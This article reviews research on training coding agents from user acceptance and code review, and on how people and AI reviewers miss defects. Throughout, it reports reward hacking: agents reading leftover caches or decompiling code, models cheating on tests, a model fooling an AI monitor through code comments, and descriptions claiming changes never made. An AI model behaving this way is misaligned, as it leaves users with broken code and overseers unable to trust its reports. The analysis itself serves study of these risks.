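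Cursor could detect that change by having engineers thoroughly search a random sample of the edits users kept for faults, then comparing the results across versions. Jackson and colleagues report no such audit, so their figures don't show whether hidden faults increased. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025), a study of software projects that adopted Cursor, also treats as an open question whether high acceptance of agents' changes means that quality holds up over months.

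### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, since any step between the user's response and the reward may have a flaw. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are "less forgiving" because they want to get something done, so Cursor can use each attempted hack as a bug report to improve the training.

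Simulated tasks have loopholes too. For a later model, Cursor created tasks by deleting a feature from a working program and rewarding the agent for rebuilding it, using the program's tests to check the result. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two cases where the agent recovered information instead of working it out. In one, it found a leftover cache from a tool that checks Python code, decoded the file format and read the definition of a deleted function. In the other, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Live training removes this kind of shortcut, because when a user asks for a new feature, there is no deleted copy for the agent to find.

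Cassano also says that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and try out tricks in the simulated one. Models working with real users have no such difference to detect.

Real users didn't prevent the two hacks in live training, though. They presumably received broken attempts and unnecessary questions, and some must have been annoyed, but the reward still favoured both habits. Cursor says its monitoring caught the questions, and doesn't mention complaints. Cursor's argument begins with the condition "If our reward truly captures what users want", and that condition failed both times.

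The argument works for faults in code when users notice the fault soon enough for their reaction to be included in the training. They will usually notice a crash or an ignored instruction in time, but they may not notice a missing input check. Most reviewers in the experiment by Braz and colleagues overlooked one, even though they were reading the code to judge it. Composer users may read the code less carefully, although they can also run the program.

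Users also differ in how readily they accept code. Cursor summarises a study of tens of thousands of its users, which found that acceptance depended on both how well the code matched what the user wanted and the user's own threshold for applying it. Acceptance of the agent's edits rose by about 6% for each standard deviation of additional experience. Experienced developers may give the agent clearer instructions, or they may be more willing to trust it. Acceptance alone can't distinguish these explanations, so a reward based on it would credit the agent in either case.

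### Similar training at other companies

Other companies also learn from what developers do with suggested code. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new model for its Copilot assistant achieved a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more "accepted and retained characters". The second measure resembles Cursor's persistence figure, and both would include faulty code if nobody noticed the fault. GitHub has also used reinforcement learning to train a Copilot model that, like Tab, predicts a developer's next edit, and has released several updates to it.

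Augment Code's *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* reports that training the company's code-completion model on developers' behaviour improved its accuracy on an internal benchmark. The improvement was about as large as the company would have expected from doubling the size of the model or the amount of training data. As with the Qwen Team's result, the test didn't depend on a user's approval. But completions are short, and their accuracy on a benchmark is weak evidence about the faults that an agent might leave in a change spanning several files.

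## How people review code written by agents

Cursor's figures come from its own product, but anyone can see what happens to agents' pull requests in public GitHub repositories. Researchers have studied these pull requests mostly through a public dataset called AIDev. None of these studies shows that an agent was trained on review outcomes. The data include Cursor's agent, but the studies group pull requests by product, not by the underlying model or how it was trained. They can therefore show where people's review of agents' code is weak, but not that an agent learned to exploit the weakness.

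### Acceptance on GitHub

Maintainers merge most of the changes that agents submit, though a smaller share than they merge from people. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests labelled as the work of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with 567 unlabelled ones by the same developers in the same projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the agent's pull requests and 91.0% of the others. The median merge took a little over an hour in both groups, and similar shares of the merged pull requests (54.9% and 58.5%) were merged without revision. Bug fixes were the most common type of revision to the agent's changes.

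The gap of seven percentage points is a poor guide to how often the agent's code was faulty. Of the 92 agent pull requests that maintainers turned down, 59 were closed without explanation. Another 11 were passed over for a different solution, and developers had opened five only to run the automated checks. Four were closed for a technical fault, such as a bug or a poor design. An agent trained on these outcomes would lose reward for many changes that had nothing wrong with them. The outcomes also don't show how many of the 475 merged changes were faulty.

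### Who reads the changes

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) counted the reviews of 33,596 agent pull requests in repositories that at least 100 GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked. Neither a person nor an AI tool had reviewed 61% of the pull requests. Only AI tools had reviewed another 23%, and a person took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

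Much of this depends on the repositories. In projects where the researchers had pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of the people's had no review. They counted a human reviewer in 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's, so by this measure agents' changes got about as much human attention as people's.

The comments differed more. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Excluding these and other commands to automated tools, people left about 0.43 comments per agent pull request and 0.74 per human one. These counts still include remarks such as "thanks" and "LGTM", so they measure scrutiny only loosely.

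*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and others, who studied 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers checked the code more carefully, or that it needed more correction.

Studies of how reviewers change over time also conflict. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests over seven months. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over roughly the same period, so these reviewers weren't becoming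 more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think reviewers were probably getting used to agents' code and inspecting it less. They point out that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, because reviewers who find fewer problems approve more and comment less. All four of the main agents were updated during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether the agents' code had improved. Approval rose more closely with each reviewer's experience than with the date, which counts somewhat against better code as the explanation. However, each reviewer gained experience as time passed, so the two effects are hard to separate.

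*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found a trend towards more oversight in another GitHub dataset. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent pull requests that maintainers merged had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for people's pull requests. Both trends could be real, because Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anyone reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues measured what reviewers did.

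Whether agents' changes get independent review more often than people's also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had told the agent to make it. The rate of independent review is higher for agents' changes if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but lower if the developer counts as the author.

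Some reviewers look beyond the diff. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) analysed 92,042 comments on agent pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change, such as a function the agent should have used. The method misses many such references, so the true share is probably higher. The pattern was similar for people's pull requests. The shop's reviewer would have needed to write a comment like this to catch the faulty invoice, but the 6.5% doesn't measure how often reviewers overlook such problems.

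### Descriptions that don't match the code

Agents write much longer pull request descriptions than people do. In the data that Watanabe and colleagues collected, the median description was 355 words for Claude Code's pull requests and 56 for the same developers' other pull requests. A long description might help reviewers or falsely reassure them, depending partly on whether it is accurate.

In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) looked for pull request descriptions that badly mismatched the code. They scored each description on whether its length suited the amount of code, whether the change touched the kinds of file it mentioned, and whether its wording fitted the task. Of 23,247 agent pull requests, 406 (1.7%) scored below their threshold. Maintainers merged 28.3% of these, compared with 80.0% of the rest.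 Those that merged took an average of 55.8 hours, compared with 16.0 hours for the others.

On these figures, an agent that wrote mismatched descriptions would lose reward, but the difference in acceptance comes largely from GitHub's Copilot. It wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and maintainers merged only eight of those. If Copilot's pull requests are excluded, maintainers merged 107 of 172 mismatched ones (62%) and about 83% of the others, so the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to about 20. The difference in merging time may also depend on a few cases. The paper's breakdown by agent covers 112 of the 115 mismatched pull requests that were merged, and those 112 took only about 34 hours to merge on average.

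Many of the rejected pull requests may have been unfinished, so their rejection doesn't necessarily show that maintainers saw through a misleading description. When two of the researchers classified mismatches between descriptions and code by hand, the most common type (45.4%) was a description that claimed changes the agent hadn't made. This type made up 74% of Copilot's mismatches. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for labels that mark work in progress.

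In a sample that people had checked, the score found only 55% of the mismatched descriptions, and about a quarter of the descriptions it flagged were fine. It also can't detect a description that matches the diff but is wrong about whether the program works. For example, "Orders of exactly 50 euros now get free delivery" would match the shop's pull request, but the invoice would still charge for delivery.

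### Security flaws that maintainers merged

If reviewers reliably noticed security flaws, the changes they rejected should contain more flaws than those they merged. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, provide data for a rough check. They identified 675 security-related pull requests written by agents and ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for patterns associated with security flaws, on each repository before and after the change. In 104 cases, the change added at least one new alert.

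| Outcome | Pull requests | With a new alert (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 (14.4%) |
| Rejected | 219 | 29 (13.2%) |
| Still open | 102 | 24 (23.5%) |

Maintainers merged changes with alerts about as readily as changes without them. They presumably knew these pull requests concerned security, unlike the first group in the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, whose instructions didn't mention security.

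However, an alert isn't a confirmed flaw. The most common type, over a third of the total, warned of text-matching patterns that could run very slowly, many of which may be harmless in practice. The numbers are also small enough that the true rate of alerts could be several percentage points higher among rejected changes. Maintainers rejected the pull request with the most alerts, 109.

Well-written commit messages made little difference to whether agents' pull requests were merged. Rabbi and colleagues used a classifier to judge whether each commit message, the note attached to a saved set of edits, explained both what had changed and why. Of the messages that did, 45.6% belonged to merged pull requests, compared with 58.0% of those that didn't. OpenAI's Codex raises the second figure because it wrote mostly poor messages and had most of its pull requests merged, so the gap doesn't show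 that good messages harm an agent's chances. For Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor, both kinds of message were almost equally likely to belong to merged pull requests.

The submitter's earlier success in the project and how readily the project merged code in general were much better predictors. An agent trained on these outcomes would have gained little by improving its commit messages, but the study doesn't test whether reviewers read or believed the messages.

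### Speed-ups that nobody checked

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,262 agent pull requests meant to make a program run faster or use fewer resources. Maintainers can check the claimed improvement by running the old and new code. In one example, an agent reported cutting the time to calculate free calendar slots from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a stricter time limit for the new test, and another approved the change with an "LGTM!" The pull request was merged just over an hour after the agent opened it, and nobody reported repeating the measurement.

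The researchers repeated the measurement for 30 merged fixes. Of these, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that its tests didn't cover. A performance fix shouldn't normally change the program's results, so some of these changes are probably functional defects, though others may be harmless. All 30 fixes had also changed a test, so they may not be typical.

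This is some of the clearest evidence that people merge agents' changes without confirming that they work. It doesn't show that agents are worse than people in this respect, because Qi and colleagues didn't rerun any human fixes. It also can't show that agents had learned to make claims that nobody would check.

The best predictor of acceptance was the repository's history with agents. Maintainers who had merged few earlier agent pull requests merged 33% of these fixes, while those who had merged nearly all earlier ones merged 84%. Maintainers also merged a larger share of fixes from agents with better records in the repository. The type of problem, the description, the tests and any attached measurements made no detectable difference. Merged fixes deleted a larger share of the lines they changed (26%, compared with 15% for rejected ones), so maintainers may prefer changes that rewrite existing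 code to ones that only add more.

Maintainers who often merge agents' work may be lenient, or they may give agents tasks that agents do well. Either way, a reward for getting code merged would depend heavily on which project the agent had worked on, unless the training could compare several attempts at the same task.

### Larger changes

Reviewers find a smaller share of the defects in large changes, but training on approval may not reward length, because maintainers are less likely to merge large changes from agents. According to Farrag's summary, Ehsani and others found this among agent pull requests in general, and Destefanis and others found it separately for every agent they examined. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents said that they judged AI-authored pull requests more by the size of the change and the prompter's expertise than by the usual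 cues about authorship.

So there is no simple reward for size. Still, a lower merge rate for all large changes doesn't rule out a higher one for faulty large changes. Suppose reviewers approve every sound change and catch 60% of faulty short changes but only 35% of faulty long ones, roughly the detection rates that Baum and colleagues measured. Suppose also that agents make more mistakes in long changes:

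| Per 100 changes | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80 | 60 |
| Faulty | 20 | 40 |
| Faulty but approved | 8 (40% of faulty changes) | 26 (65%) |
| All approvals | 88 | 86 |

Long changes have a slightly lower approval rate here, but a faulty change is much more likely to pass if it is long, so padding would help an agent that couldn't fix the fault. Real reviewers also reject some sound changes because of their size, and one maintainer in the Claude Code data closed a pull request in favour of smaller ones. In practice, padding would help only if it prevented more rejections for faults than it caused for size, and merge rates alone can't show which effect is larger.

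The penalty for size may also be weak in some settings. Only three of the 92 rejections that Watanabe and colleagues examined were because of size, though most of the 92 had no stated reason. In the security study, the number of added lines was not significantly related to acceptance.

### One company's attempt to double its output

Public repositories include hobby projects and others where nobody is responsible for review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company with established review habits. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers mainly used Cursor and Claude Code, and the study doesn't report that either was trained on the company's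 reviews.

Output per active developer roughly doubled. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

The share of changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that people approved without comment stayed at around half. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, but these figures don't measure whether the AI tools catch the defects that people miss.

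The percentages hide how much the numbers grew. The table scales them to a company that started with 100 changes a month:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person in silence | 50 | about 146 |
| No human review | 11 | about 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes grew much faster. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout the study, while the number of silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, and most of the extra changes went through without it.

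The share of changes worth commenting on is unlikely to have halved just as the workload doubled, particularly since the median change had grown from 35 lines to 61. Still, a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, and some of the changes approved this way may have needed none.

Reviewers didn't seem to review AI-authored code less carefully than other code. He et al. compared AI-authored and other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, controlling for size. The AI-authored ones were about as likely to have a human review, drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. Code across the whole company got less review because there was too much to read.

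It would be hard to teach an agent to overload its reviewers like this with training that scores each change separately, because one extra pull request barely adds to a reviewer's workload and the distraction helps every other author as much as the agent. But the overload does weaken the incentive to write sound code. In the simple model of approval, the extra reward for repairing a defect equals the chance that a reviewer would have caught it. For the third of changes that no person reviewed, human reviewers added nothing to that chance.

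### What flat revert rates can show

The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts stayed flat or fell slightly. It might have risen if thinner review had let through many more serious faults.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If a much larger share of changes had broken something obvious within days, developers would probably have reverted many of them. It also suggests that the missing comments may rarely have prevented such failures, perhaps because automated tests and AI reviewers caught the worst problems.

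The share of pull requests that were reverted stayed flat, but the number of pull requests had tripled, so the number of reverts must have roughly tripled too. Customers are affected by the total number of failures rather than the rate per pull request.

Delays also make the share look better while output is growing. Suppose developers eventually revert 2% of all changes, always three months after merging them. If the number of changes grows by 30% each quarter, about the average for this company, this quarter's reverts come from a smaller batch of older changes and amount to only about 1.5% of this quarter's pull requests. A real increase from 1.5% to 2% could therefore go unnoticed.

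Developers don't revert every faulty change they discover, because a separate fix is often enough, as with the shop's invoice. He and colleagues looked for such fixes by checking whether a developer opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days of merging an AI-authored change. Developers did so 5.3 percentage points more often than after merging other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they may have been busier overall.

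The check is crude. Developers opened a bug fix within a week of 45.5% of changes, and most of those fixes probably had nothing to do with the change before them. The check also misses any fix by another developer. He and colleagues estimate that AI use multiplied the number of bug fixes per developer by 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired new faults from AI-authored code or whether developers used AI to clear a backlog of old ones, because they didn't have records from the company's bug tracker.

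Finally, people revert only the faults they notice. A flat or falling revert rate could mean that an agent makes fewer mistakes or that its mistakes have become harder to find. He and colleagues therefore say that they can't rule out harm to quality. An audit like the one Cursor could run would help, especially if it compared changes approved without comment with changes that reviewers had commented on.

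### What practitioners say

Practitioners have their own explanations for why review might become shallower. Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads that touched on code review, and used language models to help analyse a random sample of 3,100 relevant ones. These sources contain opinions and arguments, over-represent early adopters and companies that sell AI tools, and may include some posts written by AI.

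Many contributors describe the same overload found at the company. One writes that engineers with 200 AI-generated pull requests to review are "skimming, not reading". Others blame how the code looks. One says "polish can lower the reviewer's guard", and another complains that senior engineers are "rubber-stamping code that looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs".

By contrast, Wen and colleagues saw training make programs more tangled, and evaluators fell back on a few simple tests. Both could happen, since reviewers may trust neat code too readily and be unable to follow messy code. No experiment described here has tested whether reviewers miss the same fault more often in a polished version of a change than in an unpolished one.

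Other practitioners say that AI has made them more careful. One compares it to an overconfident junior developer and says, "I read every line like it's a puzzle." Most respondents to the survey of 239 practitioners also said they initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than people's, although they described checking both in largely similar ways. People may not act as they report. By June 2025, the reviewers that Yu and colleagues followed were approving agents' pull requests about ten percentage points more often than people's in the same repositories.

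## Whether AI reviewers miss the same defects

At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI tools now review most changes. This leaves an agent rewarded for approval with much less to gain from leaving in defects that people overlook, but only if the tools catch those defects. Bugs that people missed are also harder for AI reviewers to find, but the best AI reviewer tested so far caught almost two thirds of those that later came to light.

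### OpenAI's comparison in 2024

OpenAI compared AI and human reviewers because it relied on paid contractors to rate ChatGPT's answers for training. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) argued that even experts would soon be unable to judge such answers reliably. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to critique code.

Contractors inserted subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors reviewed it. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both found substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. For mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's in 63% of cases, without knowing who had written each one.

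CriticGPT also criticised some answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When people reviewed these answers again with the critique, they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. Most of the answers weren't code, and the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. Even so, some faulty answers had clearly received top ratings in real training data.

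CriticGPT made more trivial complaints than people did and reported more bugs that didn't exist. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that these invented bugs sometimes led people to rate answers wrongly. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced reviews about as thorough as its own, with fewer invented bugs. The code was short, and each mistake was in one place. On hard competition problems, critiques did not significantly help people tell a working program from a faulty one.

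### Tracing confirmed bugs to their pull requests

Yang and colleagues built a more realistic test, CRBugBench, with 1,000 tasks based on bugs that people had found and fixed in 98 open-source projects. Half the tasks come from old review discussions in which a reviewer pointed out a bug and the author fixed it before merging. The other half come from bugs reported after the merge, which the researchers traced to pull requests using the SZZ algorithm. A language model checked the matches and rejected 37% of them. The researchers then checked a sample of 40 bugs by hand and judged 37 valid.

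Each AI reviewer received the pull request's title, description and diff, along with the project as it stood at the time. It could search the project and run code. The researchers had removed the later history, which contained the fix, and did not tell the reviewer that there was a bug. The reviewer listed its findings in order of severity, and three language models voted on whether any of the first five described the known bug.

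The best AI reviewer, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs within its top five comments and cost about $3 per review. Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%.

### Why the human figure is exactly 50%

Yang and colleagues' figure of 50% for human reviewers reflects how they built their benchmark, not a measured detection rate. They chose 500 bugs that reviewers had caught and 500 that reviewers had missed. They note that they came across about equal numbers of both kinds while building the benchmark, but they filtered the two kinds differently. A missed bug could enter the benchmark only if somebody later noticed it, described it properly and fixed it by altering existing lines.

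The figures exclude bugs that nobody ever found, which are also bugs that never reduce an agent's reward. If the same pull requests also contained 1,000 such bugs, the human figure would fall to 25%, and the figure for Opus 5 could be anywhere from 36% to 86%.

The table shows how the human and AI results overlap, with counts calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | Opus 5 found it | Opus 5 missed it | Total |
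|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers caught it | 398 | 102 | 500 |
| Human reviewers missed it | 321 | 179 | 500 |
| Total | 719 | 281 | 1,000 |

Yang and colleagues report that either people or Opus 5 found 82.1% of the 1,000 bugs. People caught 500 and Opus 5 alone caught another 321, so this figure also depends on the choice to split the sample evenly between bugs people caught and bugs they missed. With 300 caught and 700 missed, it would have been about 75%, assuming Opus 5 found the same share of the missed bugs.

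Nobody tested people and Opus 5 working together. The 82.1% figure depends on people finding the same bugs with an AI review in front of them, although experts given AI-written reviews seemed to search less for themselves. It also depends on people recognising the one correct warning in a list of several comments.

Opus 5 missed 20% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 36% of the bugs they had missed. These shares would be the same if human and AI misses were unrelated, so the blind spots partly overlap. Errors in tracing may account for some of the difference, since they affect only the bugs reported after merging.

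### Weaknesses that people and AI reviewers share

AI reviewers found fewer bugs in larger changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of file, such as code, tests and settings. These patterns remained after Yang and colleagues accounted for other differences between the tasks. The odds of finding a bug were also about 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the diff. If an AI reviewer had a 50% chance of finding a bug that wasn't visible, it would have a 72% chance of finding a similar bug that was.

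AI reviewers opened the file containing the bug in 96% of runs but identified the bug in only 56%, so they rarely failed because they hadn't looked in the right file. They mostly read code, and only about 8% of their steps involved running it. For the online shop's faulty invoice, an AI reviewer has the advantage of being able to search the whole program quickly for other copies of the comparison, but it would still have to work out that the invoice should follow the same rule as the checkout.

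Four of the models also reviewed 800 changes from two private projects at a large company, and their scores fell by up to 25.5%. In the private projects, 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source ones, but this explained only a fifth of the drop. The private code may have required more specialist knowledge. The models also can't have seen the private code during training, but they may have seen some of the open-source fixes. Their scores on public code may therefore be too high.

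Misleading descriptions caused some of the misses. In a task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model accepted a faulty condition because the pull request's description and a comment in the code stated what it was supposed to do. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 took the faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it. Yang and colleagues found such cases among 20 tasks they read closely, too few to estimate how common they are.

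### Where people and AI reviewers differ

Compared with AI reviewers, people were relatively better at catching bugs that affected maintainability, and relatively worse at catching severe bugs and those that made the program unreliable. The sampling may exaggerate both differences. A severe bug that human reviewers miss will probably cause a failure that somebody reports, so it can enter the benchmark. A maintainability problem may never be reported, so the benchmark would contain few of the ones that people missed.

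Research at Meta seems to point the other way. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI comments focus more on style and best practices than human comments do, and less on correctness and security. But the comparison was unfair, because all the human comments had led to a change in the code, while the AI sample included comments that developers had ignored.

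People also know things about a project that its code doesn't contain. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* looked at reviews of files that give instructions to coding agents. Three AI reviewers together reproduced only 6.9% of the concerns people had raised. Many of those concerns were about whether a rule should exist, and judging that is a different task from finding a bug.

### Mistakes that the writer and the reviewer share

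An AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the agent that wrote the code, especially if it is the same agent. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found 928 conversations on GitHub in which an AI tool reviewed agent-written code. In 94% of them, the agent reviewed its own work.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a different model reviews code better than the model that wrote it. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 contest problems, then reviewed their own programs and each other's, correcting them without running them. The table gives the share of programs that worked.

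| Written by | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 faulty programs, so a model can find many of its own mistakes. Claude repaired 26 of the same 33. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired three and broke 13. In this experiment, the reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more than its independence. The reviewers could rewrite the whole program, though, so some repairs may have been successful second attempts.

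Models from different companies can also lack the same knowledge. Zietsman (2026) planted bugs that broke rules from specialist fields and had four AI tools review each one five times. None found a violation of a medical rule about which codes can describe a patient's main diagnosis. In a function that calculated reserve fuel for aircraft, Claude described the wrong values as the official ones in all five runs, while Google's Gemini found the mistake every time. Claude did find five common mistakes, such as a wrong boundary, in every run. Zietsman chose these few bugs to test the idea, so they don't show how often such gaps matter in practice.

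### Reviews that named the defect and passed the patch

An AI reviewer can also find a defect and still approve the change. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment in which three Claude models reviewed 90 patches (proposed fixes) that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench. Using stronger tests and a later recheck, the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The models could run code, and each reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering.

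| Wrong patches approved, out of 55 | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 (67%) | 26 (47%) | 25 (45%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36 (65%) | 33 (60%) | 27 (49%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43 (78%) | 35 (64%) | 28 (51%) |

Opus rejected only two of the 35 correct patches at each setting. If one in six submitted patches were wrong, 91% of the patches it approved at high effort would be correct, up from 83% of those submitted.

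The models named the defect in 111 of their 290 false approvals (38%). CRBugBench would count those comments as successes, so its detection rates may overstate how many faulty changes an automated reviewer would block. An agent rewarded only on the verdict would lose no reward if the reviewer mentioned its mistake but approved the patch.

Some of these approvals may have been right. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, Opus 5.5, one of the three models tested, judged that the original bug report didn't require the behaviour that the stronger test checked. Opus at high effort approved 8 of the other 23. Two of the researchers work for a company that makes an AI review tool, but their conclusion that no setting is a strong safeguard is unlikely to help sell one.

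Opus also seemed to have memorized many of the real Django fixes during training. When its review relied on a memorized fix, it approved 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% otherwise. Opus may have accepted patches because they resembled the memorized fix, or these patches may have been harder to judge.

### Replacing human inspection

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that AI should replace human reviewers for most changes. On this view, people approve agents' code because it looks right and the tests pass, so their review slows everyone down and gives only an appearance of safety. People would still decide on high-risk changes, new architecture and code that legally requires a responsible person.

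Replacing human reviewers with AI would remove the limits set by human time and attention. An AI reviewer doesn't skim a change because 20 others are waiting. But AI reviewers also have trouble with large changes, defects outside the diff and misleading descriptions.

Monperrus accepts that an AI reviewer may share blind spots with the agent that wrote the code, and proposes requiring agreement between several independent reviewers and using specialised models for security. Yang and colleagues tested something similar by pooling findings from several reviews. Pooling three reviews by the same model raised the detection rate by about 3.5 percentage points, and pooling reviews by three different models raised it by about 2.5. Both cost more than three times as much as a single review.

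An agent trained against an AI reviewer would be rewarded for any code the reviewer passes, including code that breaks rules the reviewer doesn't know and code with faults that a confident comment explains away. An AI reviewer can also judge far more attempts than people can, which gives the agent more chances to find what the reviewer misses. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, describes an experiment in which an AI monitor became less effective during training because the model learned to mislead it with code comments.

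### Combining people and AI reviewers

Yang and colleagues recommend using AI reviewers to widen coverage while a person makes the final decision, except on small, low-stakes changes. Zhong and colleagues also favour combining AI and human reviewers. They found that over 95% of AI comments were about defects or code improvements, while people also asked for explanations, discussed tests and shared knowledge.

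Combining human and AI review helps with defects that people often overlook, and it helps most if people keep checking for them. Suppose people catch 20% of one kind of defect, an AI reviewer independently catches 60%, and a change needs approval from both. Repairing the defect then raises the chance of approval by 68 percentage points (1 − 0.8 × 0.4), compared with 20 under human review alone. If people stop checking for such defects because the AI has already done so, the gain falls to 60 points.

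Training a coding agent against combined human and AI review would favour defects that both miss. It could also reward changes that get a clean AI review, if a clean review makes people less careful. Even a correct warning helps only if somebody acts on it, and Zhong and colleagues found that developers adopted 16.6% of the AI tools' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of people's. Many of the rejected suggestions may have been poor, but developers used to dismissing poor suggestions may also dismiss a good one.

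Meta's system tries to direct people to the parts of a diff that most need their attention, instead of just adding comments. It also infers what the developer wanted, partly from the conversation with the agent, and compares this with a summary generated from the code changes alone. Because that summary doesn't use the agent's account of its work, a false account should be easier to spot.

### Relying more on specifications and tests

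Zietsman argues that without a specification, an AI reviewer can only check code against itself, and proposes writing executable specifications, which are examples of required behaviour that a computer can run as tests. For the shop, one example might be that when a customer orders goods worth exactly 50 euros, the invoice includes no delivery charge.

That specification would fail regardless of the change's length, how reassuring its description was, or the order of its files. In Zietsman's experiments, such specifications caught every planted bug, but Zietsman wrote them knowing what the bugs were. In practice, specifications miss requirements that nobody thought to write down, faults that depend on timing in a running system, and poor structure. They can also be wrong. Zietsman would therefore keep AI review for structural problems, and Shen and colleagues also see AI review as a complement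 to tests.

An agent trained against specifications would earn reward for passing them by any means. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that on hard problems, leading coding models tend to get the answer instead of working it out. Nearly every model tested attempted this, although the researchers had tried to secure the environment against it. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites an experiment in which the tests contradicted the instructions, so no honest solution could pass. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in one set.

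Adding a reward for code quality doesn't necessarily help. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes another experiment, in which a model rewarded only for quality produced empty code or comments because these scored well. The agent also shouldn't write the specifications that determine its own reward. Farquhar and colleagues trained a model this way, and it learned to write trivial tests.

A program can pass its tests by handling the tested cases separately, for example by giving free delivery on orders of exactly 50 euros but not on orders of 51. But a reviewer who reads the diff has a good chance of noticing this.
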